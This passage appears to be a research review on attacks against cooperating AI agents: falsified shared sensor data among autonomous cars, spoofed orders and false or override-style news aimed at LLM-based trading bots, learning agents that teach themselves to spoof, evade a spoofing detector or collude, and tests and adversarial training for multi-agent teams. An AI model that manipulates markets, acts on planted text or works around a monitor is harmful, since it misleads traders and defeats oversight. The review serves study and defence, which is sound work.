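The proposed remedy, TrustReflect, has each vehicle run the defence on its own data and mark doubtful areas as uncertain. Other vehicles then ignore those areas when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%, depending on the defence and the object. But a dishonest vehicle could use the same marks to withhold what it sees without losing trust.

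### Several attackers and no trusted vehicle

Checks based on agreement become less reliable when several vehicles send false data. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested up to four attackers that sent false features designed to look normal. Its defence, also called GLST, compares whole feature maps, examines uncertain areas more closely, and checks whether each partner's map has a similar structure to the receiver's. The table shows average precision, which was 91 without an attack.

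| Defence | One attacker | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 22 | 17 | 9 |
| ROBOSAC | 49 | 75 | 66 | 50 |
| LUCIA | 85 | 25 | 13 | 11 |
| GLST | 82 | 79 | 67 | 67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but almost useless against two or more, and with three attackers it did worse than no defence. It trusts vehicles whose features resemble those of the others, and the attackers' features resembled one another. The attackers in this test worked independently, so a coordinated group might do more damage.

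GLST also assumes that the receiving car's own data are accurate, but an attacker might falsify those too, for example by shining a laser into the car's lidar. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a defence that compares each frame with the previous one instead of with a trusted vehicle's data. Consecutive frames were about 80% similar in normal driving and rarely more than 30% similar under attack. The defence splits the vehicles into two groups, checks each group's results against the last good frame, and repeats this with new groups.

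The results can also be used to estimate how many vehicles are dishonest. If k vehicles are dishonest and the groups are random, the chance that a group contains none of them is about 1/2^k, so if a quarter of the results are clean, two vehicles are probably dishonest.

With two attackers among five vehicles, the defence raised average precision from 11–17 to 69–72 for one common sharing method, compared with 81 without an attack. However, the defence assumes that the first frame contains no false data, and it becomes slow in large groups. It needed about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles (10 seconds at ten frames a second) and up to 500 with 20 (50 seconds). It would probably also miss the half-metre attack, because a car that moves so little still matches its position in the previous frame.

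*Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating checks between vehicles as a core requirement. None of the defences tested so far works well against every kind of attack. Much of the recent evidence comes from one group at the University of Arizona, which produced SABER, the trust-poisoning attack and the attack on mixed fleets. The May 2026 driving study also has a lead author from that group.

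### What a car loses by ignoring the others

A car can avoid all these attacks by using only its own sensors, but it then detects less. Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026), in *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, put the benefit of sharing at 7 to 15 points of average precision in real recordings. In one dataset, data from a single roadside unit raised a car's score from 68.5 to 75.6. In a simulated dataset with many connected vehicles, a car scored 88.4 alone and 94.8 when the others shared their data.

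In that simulated set, the defences lowered the score more than the attack did. Random noise in one partner's features lowered it by only 0.7 points, because several other vehicles had seen the same objects. Two methods of screening out untrustworthy partners lowered it by 13 and 21 points, which left the car worse off than using only its own sensors. Zhao and colleagues warn that a deliberate attack could do more damage than random noise, and that real roads have fewer connected vehicles.

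The scores from Yu and colleagues give a rough idea of when sharing stops being worthwhile. In their tests, a car scored 56 alone, 81 with honest partners and as little as 11 under attack. If an attacker corrupts a share q of the frames, an undefended car does better on its own when

81 × (1 − q) + 11 × q < 56

which is true when q is above about 36%. Few attackers could interfere that often. But an average treats every frame as equally important, and an attacker could save its lies for the moment when the victim turns across oncoming traffic.

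As a compromise, a car could ignore shared data whenever its own sensors give a good enough view. This would defeat the half-metre attack when the victim has a clear view of the car that appears to move. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has found a reliable way to do this without losing the warnings about hidden objects, which are the main reason to share data. A car could also slow down for an unconfirmed warning but never treat shared data as proof that a road is clear. A false report then couldn't send the car into a gap that doesn't exist, but it could still cause needless braking, and many false reports at once might stop a whole fleet.

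### How much vehicles share today

None of the studies described here reports an attack on vehicles in public service, and few vehicles on the road could be attacked this way yet. Zhao and colleagues cite a measurement on one large road corridor where about 6% of vehicles were connected. At that rate, if a car has ten others in range, there is a 54% chance that none of them is connected. Connected vehicles also don't necessarily share what their sensors detect. Waymo, for instance, describes no live sharing of sensor data between its cars.

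The US national plan for vehicle communication reports about $200 million in active grant-funded projects, according to Zhao and colleagues. The plan aims to equip a quarter of the junctions with traffic signals in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028.

When few vehicles share data, an attacker can harm fewer people, but each victim also has fewer other vehicles whose data could contradict the false data. An attacker with a connected car needs only one other car that uses its data, as in the CARLA tests. The risk to each car that uses shared data may therefore be highest early in adoption, when the risk to traffic as a whole is small.

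Roadside units could provide an independent view where few cars are connected. In simulated tests by Zhao and colleagues, trust scores based on a roadside unit distinguished uncorrupted partners from corrupted ones better than scores based on the receiving car (0.785 versus 0.685, where 0.5 is chance). The simulator supplied the unit's exact position, which may be known less precisely in a real installation. An attacker who took over the unit could also mislead every car that relied on it.

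## Whether trading bots can be steered through the market

A trading bot can't ignore other traders the way a car can ignore data from other vehicles, because traders' orders determine the prices at which the bot buys and sells. Those orders are public, so an outsider can change what a bot observes just by placing one.

Research on trading bots deals with three separate problems. An outsider may mislead a bot with false orders or false news. Bots may learn to collude without being told to, holding back from competing and profiting at other traders' expense. Many bots may also react in the same way to one signal and move prices sharply, even if the signal is true and nobody intends harm.

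### How a false order misleads a bot

An exchange's order book lists how many shares traders are offering to buy or sell at each price. The highest price that a buyer offers is the best bid, and the lowest price that a seller will accept is the best ask. When buyers want many more shares than sellers are offering, the price often rises soon afterwards, so some bots calculate the imbalance between the two sides:

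imbalance = (B − A) / (B + A)

Here B is the number of shares that traders are bidding for and A is the number on offer.

Suppose a share has a best bid of $100.00 and each side of the book has 3,000 shares, so the imbalance is 0. Sellers ask $100.02 for the first thousand shares, $100.05 for the next thousand and $100.10 for the last. A manipulator owns the last thousand. It bids for 9,000 shares at $99.99, just below the best bid, with no intention of buying them. The imbalance rises to 9,000/15,000, or 0.6. A bot that buys whenever the imbalance exceeds 0.5 takes all 3,000 shares on offer, including the manipulator's. The manipulator then cancels its bids.

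The manipulator has earned $100 more than it would have by selling at the best bid. If the bot has to resell its shares at $100.00, it loses $170.

This is spoofing, which means placing an order while planning to cancel it before anyone can trade against it. Byrd notes in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) that US law forbids it, but that public market data are anonymous, so nobody outside the exchange can link two orders to the same trader. The bot in the example can't tell that one trader placed all 9,000 bids. It also can't treat every cancelled order as a trick, because honest traders cancel orders when prices change.

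### An attack through ordinary orders

Early attacks on trading models required more access than this. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) showed that small changes to a bot's market data could control its actions, but the attacker had to manipulate the data stream itself.

Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023), in *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, trained an attacker that could only place orders. They used a market simulator in which every order changes the order book, and tested three bots trained by reinforcement learning: a basic one, an ensemble of three algorithms, and one from a company working with the researchers. The attacker's reward combined its wealth with how much its orders changed the probabilities the victim bot assigned to its own possible actions. Each result is an average over 50 simulated trading days, and the ranges cover three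 versions of the market.

| Victim | Fall in the victim's returns | Part of its budget the attacker lost | Part of the victim's losses from trading with the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic bot | 83–95% | 14–20% | 12–18% |
| Ensemble | 74–75% | 21–29% | 14–15% |
| Company's bot | 64–71% | 38–43% | 10–14% |

The last column suggests that the attacker did most of its damage indirectly. Its orders made the order book look unlike anything the victim had seen in training, and the victim then made bad trades with other market participants.

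Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that the attack cost the attacker much less than the victim, but they compare the victim's loss as a percentage of its profit with the attacker's loss as a percentage of its whole budget. If each started the day with $100,000 and the victim would normally earn $2,000, the study's average rates imply that the attack would cost the victim about $1,300 and the attacker about $40,000.

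The attacker also needed information that an outsider would struggle to get. It saw each of the victim's decisions, and its training used the probabilities inside the victim's policy. The researchers say many trading platforms make traders' decisions public, but Byrd describes market data as anonymous. The study didn't compare the attacker with a trader placing random orders of the same size, so some of the harm may come from the presence of another large trader.

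### Bots that learn to spoof without instructions

A bot may also mislead others even if its owner only wants it to make money. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled spoofing as one of several actions available to a learner trying to increase its investments. In the paper's simulated rising market, the manipulative strategy grew the portfolio fastest.

In Byrd's 2022 experiment, a Q-learning agent could buy shares, place bids slightly below the market price, refresh or cancel them, sell, or do nothing. The experiment did not label any of these actions as manipulative. The agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each request it sent to the exchange. The market also contained 1,000 simple traders that ignored the order book and ten fast bots that predicted prices from the book's imbalance between buy and sell orders. After ten simulated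 days of training, the agent had learned to spoof.

Byrd had separately trained a detector on the orders of a hand-written spoofing program. It examined 20 actions at a time and gave each sequence a score from 0 to 1. In testing, it missed only one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and raised 36 false alarms. Byrd then used the score to steer new agents away from spoofing, either by reducing their rewards or by making suspicious actions less likely. The reduced reward was

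r′ = r × (1 − detector's score)

so an agent kept almost nothing from a trade that the detector was sure was spoofing.

| Agent | Average daily profit | Average detector score | Average daily loss of each slower imbalance bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could only buy, sell or wait | $405 | 0.00 | $1,776 |
| Free to use every action | $61,764 | 0.76 | $756,587 |
| Steered through its rewards | $19,987 | 0.07 | $86,130 |
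| Steered through its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.04 | $83,964 |

Avoiding the detector cost the agent about two-thirds of its profit, which is some evidence that surveillance makes spoofing less effective even when it catches nobody. Byrd concludes that the steered agents learned to profit without spoofing. One reason to doubt this is that the imbalance bots, shown in the last column, still lost nearly 50 times as much as they did alongside the restricted agent. The steered agents may have found a form of manipulation that the detector didn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of guidance can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises, and cites earlier work by Wang and Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its orders as those of a market maker.

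The ten imbalance bots together lost about $7 million a day to the unrestricted agent's spoofing, but the agent earned less than 1% of that. Nearly all the rest went to the simple traders, who happened to be on the other side of the bots' bad trades. An attacker who wanted to hurt rival firms would therefore do much more damage than its profits suggest.

### False news and posts

Some newer bots use large language models to read news and decide what to trade. Unlike agents that learn from their profits, these bots normally use a model that stays fixed while they trade. They are already in use. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the brokers Robinhood, Interactive Brokers and Public.com let customers connect AI agents that trade for them.

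Wang and Saxena built a simple bot around the language model GPT-4o-mini, gave it prices, technical indicators and news for 15 US shares, and then added a short piece of false text. False information changed the bot's action or the number of shares it traded in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text that tried to override the bot's instructions. Without added text, the bot repeated its original decision in all 150 control runs.

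Two messages of about 30 words worked every time on all 15 shares. One said that the company's chief executive had been arrested, and the other said that its finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Removing a named source or a word such as "BREAKING" from a successful message could cut its success rate from 100% to zero, even though the claim was the same.

The effect also depended on what the bot would otherwise have done. A set of false technical indicators changed its decision 91% of the time when it would have done nothing, but only 12% of the time when it would have bought. The real indicators already favoured buying, so the false ones added little.

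A sensible trader might well sell after learning that a chief executive had been arrested, so the bot's main failure was not checking the story. A more capable model can't check it from the text alone. GPT-4o still changed its decision in 93% of attacks that used false facts, and GPT-5 was no better. Having several agents report to a central one reduced the attacks' success rate to 9%, while letting them debate as equals left it at 74%. The researchers put the text directly into the bot's input, so their figures don't account for how hard it is to get a false post into a news feed.

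An attacker can also alter genuine headlines. The Straits Times' *Wall Street's AI race is fuelling new fears of crowded trading* describes work by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, who fooled every trading model they tested by replacing letters in headlines with almost identical characters or hiding extra text. In the worst case, altered headlines about one share on one day reduced a model's return over 14 months by about 18 percentage points, because one bad decision affected later ones.

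*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) examines whether a trading bot would learn by itself to publish misleading posts. A reinforcement learning agent chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to sound, and a language model wrote a social media post in that tone. Another bot read the posts and bought or sold according to their overall mood. The learning agent's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio.

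Once the agent could post, its average daily profit rose from $533 to $803 (about 50%). Byrd concludes that it had learned to manipulate the other bot, but the evidence is weaker than this increase suggests. The other bot's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day, so nearly all the extra profit must have come from the rest of the market, which consisted of recorded orders that could not react. Profits also varied widely between runs. If the 180 runs in each condition were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in average daily profit would range from a decrease of about $120 to an increase of about $660. Comparing matched days might give a clearer answer.

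### How bots can collude without communicating

Collusion doesn't require an attacker or false information. Suppose two bots both know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. Every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If they buy x₁ and x₂ shares, the first bot earns

x₁ × (10 − (x₁ + x₂) / 100)

When the two trading bots compete, each buys about 333 shares and earns $1,111. If each buys only 250, the price rises less and each earns $1,250. But if one buys 375 while the other buys 250, the one buying more earns $1,406, so each has an incentive to buy more than 250.

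Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simulated reinforcement learning traders can sustain this kind of restraint without any agreement, communication or intent. Goldstein (2026) described two ways this happens in a presentation for the European Central Bank's annual forum.

When there is little random trading, the bots learn price triggers. Each bot holds back as long as the price stays within a certain range. If the price leaves that range, which suggests that a rival has traded aggressively, all the bots trade aggressively for a while. This removes the benefit of cheating. In principle, an outsider could set off the same response with one large order.

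When random trading is heavy, the bots can no longer tell from the price who cheated, but they may still hold back because of a flaw in how they learn. When an aggressive trade loses money by bad luck, the bot lowers its estimate of that action and may never try it often enough to discover the mistake. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices reflect the share's value less accurately, and it becomes harder to trade without moving the price.

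### Bots that exploit trend followers

Trend followers buy when a price has risen and sell when it has fallen. Speculators can exploit this with genuine trades. If they buy together and push a share from $100 to $104, trend followers' buying may raise it to $110, and the speculators can then sell to them. The price falls back once the speculators have sold.

Human speculators would find it hard to coordinate a bubble. Once the price is far too high, each wants to sell before the others do. But if the bubble stays small, it is hard to punish anyone who stops cooperating.

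*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes simulations in which AI speculators overcame both difficulties without communicating. Earlier bots only learned to react to the current market, but these had planning modules that estimated how today's trades would affect later opportunities. They learned a series of price triggers for buying and selling. When trend following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and then profited from them. Goldstein's presentation shows prices climbing as the speculators buy together, followed by a crash-like fall as they sell. The same method can work in reverse, with the speculators driving the price of an asset too low and then buying it back.

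Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presents this as a way for informed AI speculators to manipulate trend followers. The study is the best evidence here that learning bots could steer other traders with real orders alone, but it is a simulation, and the result depends on having enough trend followers who keep following trends. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar result, that learning agents can amplify trend following, for markets where a formula sets the price.

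Regulators may struggle to act against either kind of collusion. Goldstein notes that they normally look for communication or shared intent, and these bots can collude without either.

### When many bots react to the same signal

Independent mistakes partly cancel out. If 1,000 bots each trade $16,000 of a share, and each is equally likely to buy or sell, their typical net order is

$16,000 × √1,000 ≈ $506,000

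If one false headline makes 1,000 bots sell $16,000 of a stock each, the net order is $16 million, about 32 times the typical net order if each bot independently bought or sold at random. The $16,000 is roughly what Wang and Saxena's bot committed after a successful attack. They warn that a single post could push many portfolios in the same direction, but their main tests examined one bot's decisions on 15 stocks rather than how many firms' bots would trade the same stock.

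Some evidence suggests that investors are becoming more alike. According to The Straits Times, Meng and Chen studied nearly a million holdings of institutional funds and found that portfolios became more similar as AI spread, especially among the firms that used it most. Other changes in the industry may have contributed. In their paper, *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), Meng and Chen use a model to estimate that a profitable trading signal now loses half its value in about 18 months, compared with five to seven years before AI was common.

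Whether bots act alike depends partly on how they make decisions. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues), a European Central Bank working paper that gives only its authors' views, compared Q-learning investors with investors run by the language model DeepSeek R1. The comparison used a simulated fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early.

An investor who withdrew received 1, while one who stayed could earn up to 2θ, where θ measured the strength of the economy from 0 to 1. The fund had to sell 1.25 of assets for every 1 it paid out early, so each withdrawal hurt those who stayed. Withdrawing was always better below θ = 0.5, and staying was always better above about 0.77. Between those values, the best choice depended on what the others did.

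After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning investors all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model investors had identical instructions but disagreed in the middle range of θ because they made different assumptions about one another.

The researchers then changed how the fund paid. An investor who stayed now earned up to 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average unchanged. This hardly affected the language-model investors, but the Q-learning investors began to withdraw even when staying was clearly better. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a Q-learning investor has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, each default reduces its estimate by a tenth. Five defaults in a row bring it down to

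1.6 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.94

This is less than the certain payment of 1, so the investor starts withdrawing. After that, it collects the evidence that would correct its estimate only when it happens to explore. The chance of five consecutive defaults is only about 0.03%, but they are likely to happen at some point during long training. The same kind of error raises the profits of Goldstein's bots by making them trade too cautiously, but here it costs the investors money and causes a run on the fund.

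The Q-learning investors behaved less uniformly when each received its own slightly inaccurate reading of the economy, with some withdrawing and others staying. Private readings made the language-model investors more uniform, because they all adopted the same rule for when to withdraw. A regulator therefore can't assume that more varied data will always make bots behave more independently. The fund was simplified and had no attacker, so the results don't show how bots would trade shares during a crisis.

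### Three incidents in real markets

None of the three best-known incidents is known to have depended on a learning system.

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, then recovered much of the loss within half an hour. US regulators traced the fall to an investment fund's program that was selling $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. It sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the fund's program sell faster. The crash came mainly from automated systems reacting to one another, but spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, may have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and to spoofing in the same market. Experts disagree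 about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. According to Wang and Saxena, the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Prices recovered within minutes, once it was clear the report was false. Many traders had reacted to it in the same way. Programs that scanned headlines probably sold shares, but so did people.

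In April 2023, attackers took about $25 million from sandwich bots trading on the Ethereum blockchain. These bots look for a stranger's pending purchase, buy just before it and sell just after it at a higher price. US prosecutors say that two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, offered trades as bait. They then allegedly used a software flaw to see the bots' private orders early and rearrange them, leaving the bots with nearly worthless tokens they could not resell. The bait worked because the bots responded predictably to public orders, but the theft also required the software flaw. No public evidence suggests that the bots had learned their strategy by reinforcement learning.

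The brothers pleaded not guilty to fraud and money-laundering charges. Their trial in New York ended in a mistrial in November 2025 because the jury could not agree. Prosecutors asked for a second trial, which had not begun by the end of that year.

### Why sceptics doubt the threat

One failed manipulation can wipe out the gains from many successful ones. In the order-book example, another trader might sell 9,000 shares into the manipulator's bids before the manipulator cancels them. If the price then fell by 20 cents, the manipulator would lose $1,800, as much as it gains from 18 successful attempts. Byrd's unrestricted agent had rare but catastrophic losses, probably for this reason, and Ataiefard and Hemmati's attacker lost money against every victim.

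This should deter a trader who wants to profit from the manipulation itself, but some attackers can profit elsewhere, and a saboteur may not need a profit at all. For example, a trader may accept a loss on shares if moving their price raises the value of a larger bet on an index. India's securities regulator accused the trading firm Jane Street of doing this and temporarily barred it from the country's markets in 2025. The firm denied wrongdoing.

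Manipulation is also illegal, and exchanges and regulators look for it. Exchanges can see which firm placed each order, even though other traders can't. Byrd reports that the US futures regulator resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including a record settlement of $920 million. But these penalties often come years after the trades, and a study of Korean data that Byrd cites found widespread spoofing. The law is less clear when a bot learns to spoof on its own. Under the regulator's guidance, reckless trading is not spoofing, so a firm that never intended its bot to cancel orders deceptively might not have broken the rule.

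The sceptics' best argument is that real competitors would adapt. Byrd's imbalance bots kept using the same rule while each lost hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. A real firm would switch such bots off, and stop limits might do so within minutes. The mood-reading bot in Byrd's 2025 experiment couldn't learn either, and Byrd expects that a learning version would react to the manipulation and might begin to ignore the posts. Published results therefore probably overstate how long an attack would last.

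A bot that adapts by ignoring the order book is safe from spoofing, but it loses information that is usually accurate. One that waits for a second source before acting on news will trade later than its rivals. Firms therefore have a reason to keep using signals that an attacker can fake, as long as attacks are rare.

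## Whether tests find the worst failures and retraining removes them

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far to look for weaknesses. A developer can do the same before releasing a system, then retrain the agents on whatever the test finds. This makes the system safer only if the test finds the attacks that cause the worst failures and the retrained agents can withstand attacks they were not trained on.

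### How to test a team

Developers first choose a threat model, which fixes what the attacker knows, controls and wants. They then search for the most damaging attack it allows, for example by trying random disturbances or by training an attacker. The result of the search is a measured loss:

measured loss = reward without an attack − reward under the worst attack found

The team passes if the loss stays below a threshold that the developers have set.

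Apart from sampling error, a test can only underestimate the loss from the worst possible attack, because the search may miss that attack. Suppose two teams normally win every game, and both still win 95% against the worst attack found in a test. Against the worst possible attack, the first team might still win 94% and the second only 20%.

The choice of metric can also hide damage. In the 2020 StarCraft experiment, the attack reduced wins to zero. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer attack on a single Stalker in the same battle, which lowered the team's reward further than the 2020 method did. A test that counted only wins could not have shown that the newer attack was worse.

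Thresholds have a similar weakness. Gross and colleagues count an episode as a failure if its reward R is more than k standard deviations below the policy's own average:

R < μ − k × σ

Here μ is the average reward over many ordinary episodes and σ is the standard deviation. With k = 2, a team that averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 10 fails whenever it scores below 80. An erratic team with the same average and a standard deviation of 60 fails only below −20. The definition helps find episodes that are unusually bad for one policy, but it makes the erratic team look safer. It also misses any harm that the reward does not penalise, so a robotaxi developer would also need a fixed limit on collisions.

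### Withstanding a disturbance and recovering from one

A robust team keeps performing during a disturbance, while a resilient team recovers after it ends. Li and colleagues' large 2025 study criticizes research on multi-agent learning for often treating the two as the same. The study measures robustness by the reward a team collects during the disturbance. To measure resilience, it starts a new episode from the situation the disturbance caused and measures the reward the team collects with no further disturbance.

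A city's power grid illustrates the difference between robustness and resilience. A robust grid keeps supplying electricity despite noisy sensors and small changes in demand. Resilience determines how well the grid returns to normal after an earthquake causes a blackout. A system can have either property without the other. Some policies recovered well from odd starting positions but could not handle continuing noise. Others handled the noise but recovered poorly from odd starting positions, often because such positions were rare in their training.

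StarCraft battles are poor tests of resilience because a team that loses units early does not get them back. Robotaxi fleets have more opportunity to recover, and how long a stoppage lasts matters a great deal to people stuck behind the cars.

### An early test suite

By 2022, published attacks on cooperative teams covered little beyond false observations. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) built MARLSafe, a suite with separate tests for attacks on states, rewards and actions. They argued that a team is robust only if it passes all three, because an attacker can choose which of them to target.

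They tried it on QMIX and on MAPPO, which adjusts policies directly using a central network that scores the joint situation. The teams fought two StarCraft battles, the one from the 2020 experiment and one with eleven Marines on each side.

| Test | What the attacker did | QMIX wins in the two battles | MAPPO wins in the two battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | 97%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
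| State | Slightly altered observations | 9%, 0% | 66%, 31% |
| Reward | Reversed the sign of the highest 10% of rewards during training | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Action | Controlled one team member | 0%, 6% | 0%, 0% |

Guo and colleagues write that the state test cut both methods' win rates to below 15%, but their results show this only for QMIX. Each figure also comes from just 32 games, so MAPPO's measured win rate of 66% is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 80%, and a team that lost all 32 games could still have a true win rate of up to 9%.

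In the reward test, the agents learned to run away. Hurting an enemy normally earned the largest rewards, so reversing those rewards penalized successful fighting. This attacker needs access to training, whereas the other two target a team that has already been trained.

The action test allows a traitor's effect to be compared with that of a missing teammate, a comparison that many attack studies lack. Ordinary trained teams of ten Marines beat eleven opposing Marines almost every time. Teams of eleven that included a traitor won 6% of their games or none, so the traitor seems to have done far more harm than its absence would have. The comparison is not exact, because the ten had trained as a team of ten, and a team of eleven that suddenly lost a member might do worse.

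### Whether one kind of robustness carries over to another

The 2025 study applies the same idea on a much larger scale. Its 82,620 experiments consist of 18 tasks, 34 combinations of training settings, five training runs of each, and 27 measurements (one of undisturbed performance, 13 of robustness and 13 of resilience). The tasks come from four simulators, which cover robot hands, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control on a power grid.

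Six of the 13 disturbances altered the agents' observations, and six altered their actions. Each group included random disturbances, disturbances chosen to do the most immediate harm, and disturbances learned by an attacker. The researchers applied these either mildly to every agent or more strongly to one. The last disturbance changed a feature of the surroundings, such as an object's weight.

A policy's score against altered observations was a poor guide to its score against altered actions or a changed environment. Li and colleagues point to two earlier defences whose robustness did not carry over. EIR-MAPPO protected teams against harmful actions but left them vulnerable to false observations. M3DDPG prepared agents for small disturbances to the whole team, but the agents failed when a large disturbance hit a single member.

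Agents trained with MADDPG, which adds random noise to their actions throughout training, performed best when actions were altered, while those trained with MAPPO or a related method, HAPPO, performed better when observations were altered. A developer who tests only one kind of disturbance may therefore choose the wrong training method for the attack the system later faces.

Ordinary tuning made a surprisingly large difference. Choosing the best training settings for each task raised undisturbed performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. The same settings raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing defence, by 66%. However, the researchers chose the settings partly for their scores on these disturbances, so the gains might be smaller against others. Gains this large are also a reason to distrust any study that compares a carefully tuned defence with an untuned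 ordinary team.

### Finding failures that need no attacker

Running every possible starting position through a simulator takes too long, so testers need a way to pick the promising ones. DisQ, a method that Gross and colleagues developed for this, uses the Q-values that the agents have already learned. For each starting state s, it compares the best total reward that each agent expects and adds up the differences between all pairs:

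D(s) = Σ |max Qᵢ − max Qⱼ|

If one agent expects 100 and its only partner expects 20, D(s) is 80. The tester first runs 25 ordinary episodes and finds the value of D that only a tenth of them exceed. The tester then runs episodes only from starting states where D is above this value. Checking a state requires one quick calculation per agent and no simulation.

To compare search methods, the researchers defined failure as a reward in roughly the lowest 5% of those that random testing produced. One of their games pairs a speaker, which cannot move, with a listener that must find the right landmark. These are the results when the two agents had trained separately:

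| Search method | Episodes run | Failures found | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25,000 | 1,250 | 5% |
| Genetic search | 25,000 | 2,691 | 11% |
| Genetic search with DisQ | 4,444 | 1,008 | 23% |

A genetic search recombines and slightly changes the starting positions that produced the worst results. Each episode was about twice as likely to reveal a failure with DisQ as with the plain genetic search, but the plain search found more failures overall because it ran over five times as many episodes. DisQ is therefore most useful when each episode takes a lot of computation to simulate.

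Adding DisQ did not always help the genetic search find failures. In a navigation task for three agents that shared a network, 21% of episodes failed under the genetic search alone, compared with 6% with DisQ. DisQ also worked less well on partly trained agents, whose Q-values were still inaccurate.

The larger limitation is that many failures occur without disagreement. In a game where a knight and a wizard fight zombies, between 63% and 85% of failures never showed an unusual gap. In the two-agent navigation task with separate networks, 60% of failures showed one only after the episode began, too late for a method that checks the starting state.

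For example, the two cars that each expect the other to wait both assign going a value of about 10 points. Their Q-values match, but both cars go and they crash.

DisQ also involves no attacker, so a team that passes could still fail if someone falsifies a radar reading. The method needs access to Q-values, which some training methods do not produce.

### Training against an attacker

Once a test has found an attack, the obvious response is to add it to the training. In adversarial training, an attacker learns to make the team fail, the team practises against that attacker, and the two steps usually alternate. Mathematically, the team looks for the policy π that does best under the worst attack v:

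max over π of [min over v of R(π, v)]

In practice, testing does not reliably find the worst failures, and retraining does not reliably remove them. The attacks found depend on how well the attacker was trained, and retraining prepares the team only for those attacks.

Training against an attacker that adapts makes a team harder to exploit than training against one that doesn't. *Learning to Contest* (2026) describes cooperative agents that face free-riders. The researchers measured how much a free-rider could gain by learning the best response to a fully trained team, on a scale where values near 1 mean almost no advantage. Teams trained against a fixed free-rider scored between 1.8 and 2.2, while those trained against a learning one scored about 1.2 to 1.5. Whether teams trained against one learning opponent, four, or a whole league made no clear difference.

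The wolfpack study gives the clearest comparison of attacks and defences. Lee and colleagues attacked one StarCraft agent and then the teammates that came to its aid. The table shows average win rates over six battles.

| Team | No attack | Random attack | Older learned attack | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX with ordinary training | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| RARL, trained against an adapting attacker | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
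| ROMANCE, trained against the older learned attack | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL, trained against the wolfpack attack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The ordinary team was the same in every column, yet its apparent robustness halved from the random attack to the strongest. The ROMANCE results show that agreement between tests can be misleading. ROMANCE won almost 88% of games under both the random attack and the older learned one, but lost about four in ten under the wolfpack attack. Part of this difference arises because the wolfpack attacker can disrupt several agents at once, while the older one disrupts them one at a time. A developer who considered only single-agent attacks would still have missed this weakness.

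Retraining worked well against the attack it targeted. WALL won 93.4% of games under the wolfpack attack, 54 percentage points more than the ordinary team, and also did better against the weaker attacks. Its win rate without an attack was no lower than the ordinary team's. Other defences did lower that rate, and RARL's was 6 points below the ordinary team's.

### Attacks that break up a team

A year later, some of the same researchers found an attack that sharply reduced WALL's win rates. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack, which targets the influence that agents have on each other. At the start of each episode, the method randomly divides the team into two groups. It then blanks out the parts of each agent's observation that reveal most about the other group, and sometimes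 replaces an agent's action with the one that gives the other group the least information. Win rates also fell sharply for other teams that had done well against the attacks they trained on.

The researchers then trained a new team, IBAL, under these conditions. It did better than the earlier defences across the attacks they tried and when a teammate was missing. With one of eight Marines disabled, IBAL won 88% of its games, while a version trained with misleading observations instead of blank ones won only 39%. Training without information about teammates seems to prepare agents well for losing them.

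Replays showed that the agents had learned to take over from each other. A healthier Marine moved to the front when another was in danger, and injured units walked to a medical unit that the attack had driven away. These habits reduce the dependence on any one member that made the StarCraft teams in earlier experiments so fragile.

Agents became more robust as the attacker split off larger groups during training, but very large groups made the battles so difficult that the agents learned less. In one battle, splitting off a single agent worked best. Lee and colleagues also report that the method moderately increases computing time and adds settings for developers to choose.

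### Treating a teammate as possibly hostile

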